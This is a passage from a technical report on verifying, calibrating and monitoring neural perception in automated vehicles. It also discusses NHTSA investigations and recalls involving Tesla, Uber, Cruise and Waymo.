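All of this took place in simulation, with one camera and a network that only had to steer, not brake or detect people. The permitted steering error shrinks with the square of the speed, from 0.84 degrees at the tested 20 mph to 0.21 degrees at 40 mph, so proofs would be much harder to obtain at ordinary speeds on arterial roads.

The blended images may also be unlike anything a camera would record. Fog weakens contrast exponentially with distance. If full-strength fog leaves a nearby lane marking with 90% of its contrast and a distant one with 10%, fog of half the density leaves the square root of each, which is 95% and 32%. An equal blend of the clear and foggy images (s = 0.5) leaves 95% and 55%, so the distant marking is much easier to see than it should be. Raising s to 0.76 corrects the distant marking but makes the nearby one too faint. No single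 value of s reproduces half-density fog across the whole image.

Blending noon and night images causes a similar problem. The simulator turns on the car's headlights after sunset, so the blend shows faint headlight beams in weak daylight.

Small differences of this kind can change the steering. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog, which matched the simulator's fog images fairly well (an R² of 0.848, where 1 is a perfect match). They dropped it for blends because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Each blend starts and ends with a simulator image, but the team reports no such comparison for the images in between. An easy test would be to render fog at a few intermediate densities and check that the steering stays within the proved limits, though this would not address the differences between simulated and real fog.

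### How large a network verifiers can handle

The best public measure of verifiers is VNN-COMP, a yearly competition. The organisers supply networks, questions about them and a time limit. A typical question is whether tiny changes to the pixel values can change a classifier's answer. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the winner was α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to CROWN. It produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples on the main benchmarks.

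It won again the next year, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-place verifier in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

The networks in this work vary greatly in size, and so do the sets of images that the verifier has to cover:

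| Network | Input image | Size of network | Images in each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering networks (Ghalan and colleagues) | 84 × 28 pixels on the highway | 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs | Blends of two images |
| Detector in VNN-COMP, based on YOLOv2 | 52 × 52 pixels | Much smaller than the original YOLOv2 | Small changes to any pixel |
| VGG-16 classifier in VNN-COMP | 224 × 224 pixels | 138 million weights | Changes to between one pixel and all of them |

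An ordinary ready-made detector such as YOLOv8-L has about 44 million weights and usually takes images of 640 × 640 pixels, about 150 times as many pixels as the detector in the competition. Carmakers seldom publish the sizes of their own networks. A car also has several cameras, which add to the number of pixels to process.

The difference in resolution matters for safety. Ghalan and colleagues' camera recorded 640 × 480 pixels with a 90-degree view. In such an image, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is about 25 pixels tall at 22 metres, the detection distance that Feifel and colleagues calculated for 30 km/h. Shrinking the whole image to a width of 52 pixels would reduce the pedestrian's height to 2 pixels.

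The number of weights alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove limits on a network's output. VGG-16 has more weights than YOLOv8-L, but the competition includes only 18 questions about it, and the easiest of these change only one pixel. The difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs can be either positive or zero within the set of images, because only those need straight-line limits or separate cases.

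When a network is too large for a proof, some verifiers offer a statistical guarantee instead. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, applied one to a small YOLO detector from the 2023 competition. They picked three of its 72 questions and confirmed each in about two minutes, using 9,230 random samples per question. The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of new samples will give an output inside the calculated limits.

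This is closer to testing than to proof, because up to one sample in 1,000 may fall outside the limits. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, 6,905 random samples without a failure would support an equally strong claim about any one question. The samples are also only small random changes to one image, so they don't cover other pedestrians or other weather.

An exact method can fail to settle questions about even small networks. Tumlin and colleagues tested their tool, NNV3, on networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs. With 15 minutes for each question, its exact method settled 11 of 20 questions about one safety rule and 12 of 20 about another. A faster approximate method took about a second per question but left 7 undecided for the first rule and 8 for the second. Other verifiers may do better on these networks, since NNV3 aims for breadth.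 However, NNV3 does not yet support attention layers, which many recent perception networks use.

Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort tiny photographs into ten classes. One network had to withstand shifts of up to 2 steps in each pixel value, on a scale of 255. It classified 83.5% of the unchanged photographs correctly, and the verifier proved 66.0% of all the photographs safe against such shifts. When another network of the same design had to withstand shifts of up to 8 steps, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Eight steps are about 3% of the brightness scale, far less than the difference between day and night.

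### The gap between testing and proof

In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) measured how many cases a verifier leaves undecided. Their network has about 657,000 weights and finds 23 marked points on a parked aircraft in a 64 × 64 pixel image. Other software uses these points to calculate the aircraft's position. They pasted people, vehicles and similar objects into the images, then tried to verify the network on every blend of the original with one to four altered versions. For comparison, they ran the network on 100 random blends per image.

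The table gives results for the simplest case, one pasted object that did not touch the aircraft. The widest tolerance allows the estimated position to be off by 10 degrees in rotation, 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third.

| Tolerance | Images that passed the random tests | Images proved |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 99.5% |
| Half | 100% | 99.0% |
| One fifth | 100% | 71.6% |
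| One tenth | 88.7% | 10.3% |

At the strictest tolerance, many more images pass the tests than can be proved. The 100 random blends may have missed some failures, but Luo and Liu attribute the gap to loose limits on the network's output. When four pasted objects overlapped the aircraft, all the images passed the tests at the full tolerance, but the verifier could prove only 51.6% of them. Of the cases studied, these overlapping objects are the closest match to a pedestrian half hidden by a van.

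### Errors in the verifiers themselves

Verifiers can be wrong. In the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools gave answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from one tool, which relies on sampling and does not claim strict proofs. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences, the number of tools giving such answers rose to five. α,β-CROWN gave none in either case.

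Rounding matters because a car's computer calculates with limited precision. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that broke a requirement on one type of hardware but not on another. A developer who wants to use a proof as safety evidence should therefore check it with a second, independently written verifier and leave a margin larger than the rounding errors of the car's chip.

### No formula for a pedestrian

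Stating what to prove is the harder problem, and faster verifiers would not solve it. Ren and colleagues define a requirement as a condition on the inputs together with a condition on the output. Requirements are straightforward to write for the collision-avoidance networks because the five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so people can write a rule about distances and speeds that a verifier can check.

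The output condition for a pedestrian detector is also manageable. The competition's YOLO benchmark requires at least one box to report the same object with a score above the threshold after any small change to the pixels. This permits false detections elsewhere in the image, but engineers could add a rule against them.

The input condition prevents such a proof because it would have to cover every image that contains a pedestrian in the car's path, and nobody can write that as a formula. Such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the car would not need the network.

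Researchers therefore start from an image that people have already labelled and prove limits on the network's output for small changes to it. If each of the 8,112 values in a 52 × 52 colour image can stay the same or move one step up or down, the set contains about 10³⁸⁷⁰ images. To a person they all look the same, with the same pedestrian in the same pose and light, so the number of images a proof covers does not measure their variety. The same is true of the 10¹³³ combinations of fog strength, which all come from one road.

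Physical changes in these benchmarks can be just as small. One set of questions in the competition involves camera movements of as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 30 km/h travels in about a millionth of a second. Widening the set of allowed changes does not help much. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set of pixel changes large enough to include a night image also includes images that no camera could produce, and the network may fail on those and still be safe.

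Another option is to let a generator network define the inputs. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the generator draws a road scene with a vehicle ahead, given the vehicle's distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the true value over small ranges of those five numbers. This gives the verifier a precise definition of "a vehicle 20 metres ahead". But the definition comes from a network trained on examples, so a proof does not cover any vehicle the generator would never draw.

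Ghalan and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the network with itself. Their requirement limits how far the steering angle may move from the one the network chose in the clear image, so it needs no definition of a lane. It extends a metamorphic test to a continuous range. Because such a test checks only that outputs are consistent, a detector that always missed the pedestrian would still pass. Engineers therefore have to test whether the clear result is right, as the team did by first driving each network in clear conditions.

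How the output condition is defined can matter as much as the verifier. An earlier method set a separate error limit for each of the 23 points on the aircraft, while Luo and Liu limited the errors jointly, according to their effect on the estimated position. For the same network and images at full tolerance, the earlier method proved 95 of 200 cases and the joint method proved 199. At half the tolerance, the earlier method proved none and the joint method proved 196 of 198. The equivalent for a pedestrian detector would be to derive the permitted error in a bounding box from the car's stopping distance.

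The braking requirement also concerns a whole encounter, not a single image. Until recently, the competition's standard format could not express a rule about several runs of the same network, but Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 version can. Engineers could now specify that a detector must report the pedestrian in at least one of 12 successive images, though they would still have to supply the images.

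Requirements are easier to state for the modules after the detector, because their inputs are positions and speeds. An engineer can specify that the planner must stop the car short of any reported pedestrian, and a verifier can check that it always does if the planner is small enough. Such a proof does not cover a pedestrian whom the detector never reported.

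## Detecting perception errors while driving

Before releasing a car, engineers test its object detector by comparing the boxes it draws with labelled images, and they prove what they can about it. On the road nobody labels the images, so the car cannot count the objects it misses. Instead, a runtime monitor checks for indirect signs of error while the car drives, such as a low confidence score, an unusual image or an object that suddenly vanishes.

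### Calibrated confidence scores

The confidence score is the cheapest sign to use because the detector already produces it. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the boxes scored 0.8 contain a real object. The standard measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, give the formula. Engineers run the detector on labelled images that it did not train on, sort the n boxes into bins by score, and add up over the bins:

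ECE = sum of (boxes in bin / n) × |share of boxes that are real − average score|

For 1,000 boxes in three bins, the calculation might look like this:

| Boxes in bin | Average score | Share that are real | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.075, so the scores are off by 7.5 percentage points on average. They are too high for the boxes with the highest scores and too low for those with low scores. The simplest correction, histogram binning, replaces every score in the top bin with 0.90, the share of boxes in that bin that turned out to be real. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to scores. Mao and colleagues compared seven corrections of this kind and kept the one with the lowest ECE.

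A detector can have a low ECE even if its scores are uninformative. In the table, 730 of the 1,000 boxes are real, so a detector that gave every box 0.73 would have an ECE of zero, but a pedestrian and a shadow would get the same score. The Brier score penalizes this. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a real object, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. If all boxes within each bin have the same score, the detector in the table has a Brier score of 0.173, compared with 0.197 for the constant detector.

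Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose that boxes scored 0.8 are real 90% of the time by day and 50% of the time at night, and that three quarters of them come from daytime images. Overall, 80% are real, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated even though the score is too low by day and too high at night. Teams therefore need to calculate the ECE separately for each condition. Calibration cannot help when the detector produces no box for a pedestrian, because there is no score to correct.

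### Disagreement between several networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Suppose five of them score the same patch of pavement at 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.59, which a single network might also have given. Unlike a single score, the standard deviation of 0.36 shows that the networks learned different answers for this kind of image. This tends to happen when the training data held few similar examples, so each network's answer depended on chance differences in training. A monitor can raise an alarm when the standard deviation passes a limit.

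Networks trained on the same images can make the same errors. If the training data contained no wheelchair users, or the annotators overlooked most of them, all five networks may fail to detect one on the pavement, and the spread of their predictions will be close to zero. Training the networks on different data reduces this problem, though few teams have five large datasets.

Running five networks also takes about five times the computing. If that added a tenth of a second to the processing, a car at 50 km/h would travel another 1.4 metres before it reacted. Engineers can save time by letting the networks share all but their last few layers, but the networks then make more of the same errors.

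### Unfamiliar images

Another kind of monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, without using the detector's output. Mao and colleagues mention two ways to measure this. One uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. An autoencoder trained on ordinary driving rebuilds ordinary roads well but a dust storm badly, so a large rebuilding error signals an unfamiliar image. The other stores features of representative training images and measures how far the new image's features are from the nearest stored ones.

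Neither method needs examples of failures, which makes both attractive for unforeseen conditions. But the images they find unfamiliar are not always the ones the detector gets wrong. They may flag a bus in carnival paint that the detector has found, yet treat a dusk scene as normal when the detector has missed a pedestrian in a dark coat.

A score for the whole image can also miss small objects. In Ghalan and colleagues' camera images, a pedestrian 22 metres away would fill less than 0.1% of the picture, so even a very unusual pedestrian hardly changes the score. The method is better suited to problems that affect most of the image, such as fog, glare or a dirty lens. Engineers can score small patches instead, but each patch adds another chance of a false alarm.

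If engineers know which conditions impair the cameras, they can train a classifier to recognise those conditions directly. This is more reliable for those conditions but may not help with others.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin around a new prediction. Suppose a program estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. Engineers run it on 99 separate encounters for which they know the true distance, sort the errors by size and take the 90th smallest, say 1.8 metres. When the program next estimates 40 metres, the monitor reports a range of 38.2 to 41.8 metres, and the planner can brake as if the vehicle were 38.2 metres away.

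The interval contains the true distance with a probability of at least 90%, provided the new encounter comes from the same source as the other 99. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds for any network, but one that estimates distance badly gets a wide interval. For M past errors and a permitted failure rate α, the rank to use is (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 encounters, because with fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of errors.

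The monitor's stated confidence is valid only if the new encounter comes from the same source as the old ones, so a hundred successive frames from one drive do not qualify. Distribution shift also breaks this assumption. If fog makes 40% of the errors larger than 1.8 metres, the monitor will still report a margin of 1.8 metres and a confidence of 90%, but the interval will contain the true distance only 60% of the time. Taylor and colleagues measured an example of this failure when a threshold they had set on clear days let through too many misses at night.

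Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average. If a tenth of encounters happen at night, a monitor could cover 94.4% of daytime encounters and only 50% of night encounters and reach 90% overall. Calibrating a separate margin for night fixes this if the team has enough night encounters and the car can determine which margin to apply.

Mao and colleagues applied the method to the safety of the whole car instead of a single measurement. Their program uses recent camera images to estimate the chance that the vehicle will still be safe, for instance still on the track, a set number of frames later. One network compresses the images, a second predicts how the compressed scene will develop, and a third classifies the predicted scene as safe or unsafe. They tested the program on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and small physical "donkey cars" that race using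 a camera.

Forecasting the scene first worked better over long horizons than predicting safety directly from images. Predicting a calibrated probability was also easier than predicting a plain "safe" or "unsafe". To put a margin on each probability, the team sorted held-out predictions into bins of equal size and drew many random batches from each. For every batch, they compared the average predicted probability of safety with the share of cases that stayed safe, then ranked the differences as in the distance example.

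That margin applies to the average of a group of predictions and is valid relative to the data in the bins, so it does not guarantee the accuracy of a single prediction, such as the one for the next bend. Drawing more batches adds no new drives, so the margin can be no more representative than the recordings. Each calibration example came from a separate run to meet the independence requirement.

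Distribution shift is harder to deal with. Mao and colleagues expect that on an unfamiliar course the predicted chance of safety will become less certain and the interval wider. But each bin's margin is fixed in advance, so the interval widens only if the program's confidence falls. A wrong prediction made with high confidence still gets a narrow margin.

They also adapt the judging network to each image while the vehicle drives. The program makes several altered copies of the image, for example cropped or recoloured, and adjusts the network so that its average output across them becomes more confident. In their tests, this kept accuracy high and substantially lowered false positives under distribution shift. Because the adjustment uses no labels, it can make the network more confident in a wrong answer, with nothing to correct it. The network used on the road also differs slightly from the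 one the engineers tested.

### Physics and the previous frames

Some errors contradict common knowledge about the world. A pedestrian 22 metres from Ghalan and colleagues' camera should appear in a box about 25 pixels tall. If the detector reports a box 80 pixels tall at that distance, the person would be 5.5 metres tall, so the distance or the class must be wrong. Similarly, a pedestrian who appears to move 5 metres between two frames a tenth of a second apart would be travelling at 180 km/h, which is impossible on foot.

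A monitor can also check detections against earlier frames. A pedestrian in plain view cannot vanish from one frame to the next, so if one is detected in ten frames and missing from the eleventh, the monitor can flag the disappearance and let the planner act as if the person were still there. These rules need little computing, and an assessor can read them, unlike the networks they supervise.

Physical plausibility checks do not flag an object that the detector never reported, and they also miss errors that are consistent over time, such as steadily labeling a person on a bench as part of the bench. They can even cause misses if used carelessly. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van appears suddenly, just as a false detection does, so a rule that deletes every box without a history will remove or delay the detection when a quick reaction matters most. It is safer to use these checks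 to raise alarms than to remove boxes.

### What the car can do after an alarm

The gentlest response is to drive more cautiously by slowing down, leaving a larger gap and keeping boxes with lower scores than usual. With the half-second delay and 6 m/s² of braking assumed in the earlier examples, a car at 110 km/h needs 93 metres to stop. If fog has cut the detector's range to 50 metres, the car has to slow to about 78 km/h to be able to stop within that distance. It can do this without human help, and a false alarm delays the passengers only slightly.

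A driver may need several seconds' warning to take over from the car safely. If the driver takes two seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake, a car moving at 110 km/h travels 61 metres before the brakes act and another 78 metres while stopping. The warning therefore has to come at least 139 metres, or about four and a half seconds, before the car reaches a stationary vehicle. If the warning comes one second before impact, when the car is 31 metres away, the car will hit the vehicle before the driver can brake.

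A driverless car has no driver to warn, so it must slow down and then find somewhere safe to stop. Stopping in the lane is a poor choice in fog because drivers behind may not see the car.

### What false alarms cost

Setting a monitor's threshold, like a detector's, involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames at 10 frames per second raises 360 false alarms an hour. If the errors were independent, requiring three flagged frames in a row would reduce this to one in about 28 hours. In practice, false alarms come in runs, so the reduction is smaller. The requirement also delays real alarms by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

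When a danger is rare, most of a monitor's warnings can be false. Suppose visibility becomes dangerously poor on one drive in 1,000, and a monitor detects 90% of those drives but raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In 100,000 drives, it gives 90 correct warnings and 999 false ones. A driver who learns that about eleven in twelve warnings are false will be slow to react to the real ones.

Tesla's "phantom braking" is the best-documented example of a car acting on things that were not there. In February 2022 the American regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, after drivers complained that their cars had braked for no reason with cruise control or a more advanced driver assistance feature running. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026) reports 25,900 incidents, about one for every 27 cars. Typically, a car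 travelling at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road, and most pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

NHTSA identified no collisions. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring action, citing the low hazard, but noted that closing a case is not a finding that no defect exists. The episode suggests that needless braking of this kind is mostly an annoyance, at least while a driver can override it. But that annoyance gives a company a strong reason to raise its thresholds and accept more missed hazards.

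### A second sensor and shared causes

All the monitors described so far may depend on one camera. A second type of sensor, such as lidar, can detect the object independently, and a disagreement between the two signals a possible error. If camera and lidar each miss the pedestrian in one encounter in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the pedestrian in one encounter in a million.

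Fog, heavy spray or an object that one team left out of both sensors' training data can make both sensors fail at once. If each sensor misses one encounter in 1,000 and 5% of those misses come from such shared causes, both sensors miss 0.05 × 1/1,000, or one encounter in 20,000, not counting misses that coincide by chance. That is about fifty times the rate of one in a million expected if the sensors failed independently.

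| Share of misses with a common cause | Both sensors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 19,600 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |

If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and share 5% of their misses, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 19,600. Halving the misses they don't share improves this only to one in 19,900, while halving the shared misses improves it to one in 38,600. Developers therefore gain most by looking for conditions that defeat both sensors. A third sensor helps if those conditions don't affect it. Radar works in fog, so if fog caused the shared misses, adding a radar that missed one pedestrian in ten would reduce them from one in 20,000 to about one in 200,000. If the cause also defeated the radar, the rate would stay at one in 20,000.

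The arithmetic also holds only if the car responds when either sensor reports a pedestrian. The car then responds to the false detections of both. If it responds only when both sensors report a pedestrian, false detections become rare, but the car misses every pedestrian that either sensor misses. That is about one in 500, which is worse than one sensor alone.

Measuring the portion of misses with a shared cause is difficult because the car logs no detection when both sensors miss a pedestrian, so someone has to find the pedestrian in the recordings by hand. Of every 1,000 encounters the camera misses, the lidar should also miss one if the sensors fail independently, and about 50 if 5% of the camera's misses have a cause that also affects the lidar. That difference is large enough for a modest sample to refute independence.

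### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 feature. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a degradation detection system as part of that change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is a runtime monitor for known bad conditions. It is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver, who then has to take over.

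NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, numbered PE24031, in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD running entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them the car killed a pedestrian. The case has grown since then:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | The fatal crash |
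| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its crash report to NHTSA and starts work on an update to degradation detection the next day |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens PE24031, with four crashes and an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, with nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
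| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September |

The 3.2 million vehicles are those with FSD, not cars in which NHTSA has found a fault. Seven of the nine crashes are known from mandatory crash reports or the press, and two from Tesla. One person died and one was injured. Just Auto, a trade news site, reports two injury crashes besides the fatal one, but NHTSA's form records two injury incidents and only one injury. This is probably because NHTSA counts the fatal crash as one of the two incidents.

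In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, failed to alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A monitor that checked against earlier frames might have caught the loss of a tracked vehicle, but not a vehicle that FSD had never detected. The detector and its monitor also depended on the same cameras, so glare could disable both at once.

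Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and estimated that its update "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it at the time. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and Tesla's estimate implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, three out of nine would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 70%. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concerns cover both the original system and the updated one.

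The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate, because the company has not published how far its cars drive on FSD in fog or glare.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the letter of 2 July, is a good guide to what an assessor should ask about any runtime monitor. NHTSA wants to know:

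- how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, then to alert the driver, and then to disengage;
- how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses the monitor produced in testing, and at what threshold;
- how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or dust;
- how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sun;
- what Tesla gave up in missed detections when it reduced false braking.

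NHTSA also asked about Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove the chime, and it wants the studies behind that decision. Fewer drivers will ignore a less annoying warning, but some will not notice it. The agency suggested that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) explains why this is likely with a system that usually works. Drivers become less vigilant as the car handles routine traffic smoothly, so they depend on the alert more than the instructions assume.

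Tesla's publicity may add to this. NHTSA asked the company to justify 15 public statements, including a reply by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Musk was answering a post about FSD's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline for submitting crash data, a list of design changes and an account of driver alerts to 23 September. In October, Digital Trends described the analysis as still under way, and by 5 December 2026 news reports had mentioned neither a recall nor a closure. Outsiders can check little of the evidence. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the agency's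 case page, nearly all of them redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons Musk gave for dropping radar. The first is that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise. Radar produces ghost objects, and when it detects something that the cameras do not, the software has to choose between them, so a weaker sensor can make the combined result worse. Musk's second reason is that people drive with their eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same, and that they are the only way to build a car that can drive anywhere.

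Supporters of cameras can also cite Mao and colleagues, who are not party to the dispute and observe that camera-only systems do without maps and other sensors and adapt more readily to new roads. Tesla says that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or more than 200 million miles a day, and argues that this prepares FSD for very rare situations. In April 2025 it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare, and NHTSA has asked for the tests.

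Radar can detect a vehicle through fog or dust that blinds a camera, so a Jalopnik article questions why a car should be limited to human senses. The article makes the same claim for lidar, although fog weakens lidar too. Waymo's comparison of its own sensors also supports using several kinds. Using several makes it less likely that all of them fail at once, as long as they fail in different conditions. The fact that people drive by sight is a weak argument for relying on cameras alone, since fog and low sun cause human drivers to crash too.

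Evidence on phantom braking supports both sides of the debate over removing radar. NHTSA found that increases in some of Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. If radar had been the main source of noise, phantom braking should have decreased. But complaints also rose with publicity, and they nearly disappeared while the cars still had no working radar, so software solved most of the problem.

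In fog or dust, even an excellent degradation monitor can only establish that the cameras cannot see, whereas a radar may still detect a stopped vehicle ahead. The case for using several types of sensors is therefore stronger than the case for cameras alone in these conditions, and a camera-only car has to compensate by slowing down early or refusing to drive. Nine crashes without a mileage figure are not enough to determine whether camera-only cars are more dangerous overall.

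A recall could not easily fix the problem either. Jalopnik notes that Tesla could in theory be told to reactivate the radar in its older cars, but cars built since Tesla stopped installing it have none. The likely remedy for those cars is another software update that gives earlier warnings or lowers the speed in poor visibility.

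## What crashes and recalls show about perception

Crashes and recalls reveal errors that a developer's tests and monitors missed. Companies seldom publish their software's moment-to-moment output, but regulators can demand it, so official reports give outsiders their best view of how perception fails on the road. A crash alone does not show that perception failed, because a car that hits a pedestrian may never have detected the person, or may have detected them in time and then failed to brake.

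### Four questions to ask about an incident

To tell such cases apart, a reader can follow the hazard along the chain from sensor to brake and ask four questions in order:

1. Sensed: did light, laser pulses or radar echoes from the hazard reach the car's sensors? For a child behind a parked van, the answer is no until the child steps out.
2. Detected: did the software report that something was there?
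3. Classified: did the software identify it correctly, including its state and what it means for traffic? A row of cones is a set of small objects, but it can also mean that a lane is closed.
4. Acted on: did the car predict, plan and brake as the situation required?

If any of the first three questions is answered no, the car failed to perceive or understand the hazard. If only the last is answered no, it failed to respond. An answer counts as yes only if the car completed that step early enough to stop.

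An early failure can hide a later one. If a car drives past a closure sign it did not recognise, nobody learns whether it would have stopped for a sign it did recognise. Fixing the recognition may then expose a fault in how the car responds.

A manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States explains the defect in its own words on NHTSA's Part 573 form, usually without data that an outsider could check. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, instead reconstructs events from recordings and other evidence.

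### Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, and the test driver was looking at a phone. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. With the half-second delay and 6 m/s² of braking assumed in the earlier examples, the car needed 42 metres to stop, so it had to start reacting about 2.1 seconds before impact.

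The sensors and the detector had therefore detected Herzberg in time, and the failure began with classification. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between labels several times before settling on a bicycle. With each change it discarded the history of her movement, so it often predicted that she would stay where she was. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, a delay held back the brakes for a further second. Uber had added that delay to stop the car braking for false detections.

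On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one. The pedestrian's legs were in a side camera's view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

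A rule that kept the car still until it had accounted for everyone nearby would have prevented the dragging, even with the same detector. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed how they respond after a collision. Cruise's first crash report to NHTSA left out the dragging, which is a good reason to wait for a second source before answering the four questions.

### What the Waymo recalls cover

A robotaxi recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars drive, without any car returning to a garage. Every car with the same software has the same defect, so the number of vehicles recalled mostly reflects the size of the fleet and is a poor measure of how serious the defect is.

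News reports sometimes confuse the vehicle counts of different recalls. The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, notes a press report that gave 3,871 vehicles, the number in Waymo's July filing, for the recalls of November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for each of the November recalls. The figures for the three earlier recalls below come from the forms Waymo filed with NHTSA.

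| Subject | Filed | Vehicles | Where the sequence failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Response |
| Flooded roads | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Response |
| Freeway construction zones | 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | Classification, response or both |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Not yet clear |
| Police hand signals | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Response, after the officer went out of view |

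### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on before the arm folded back. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists this as the first known event of its kind.

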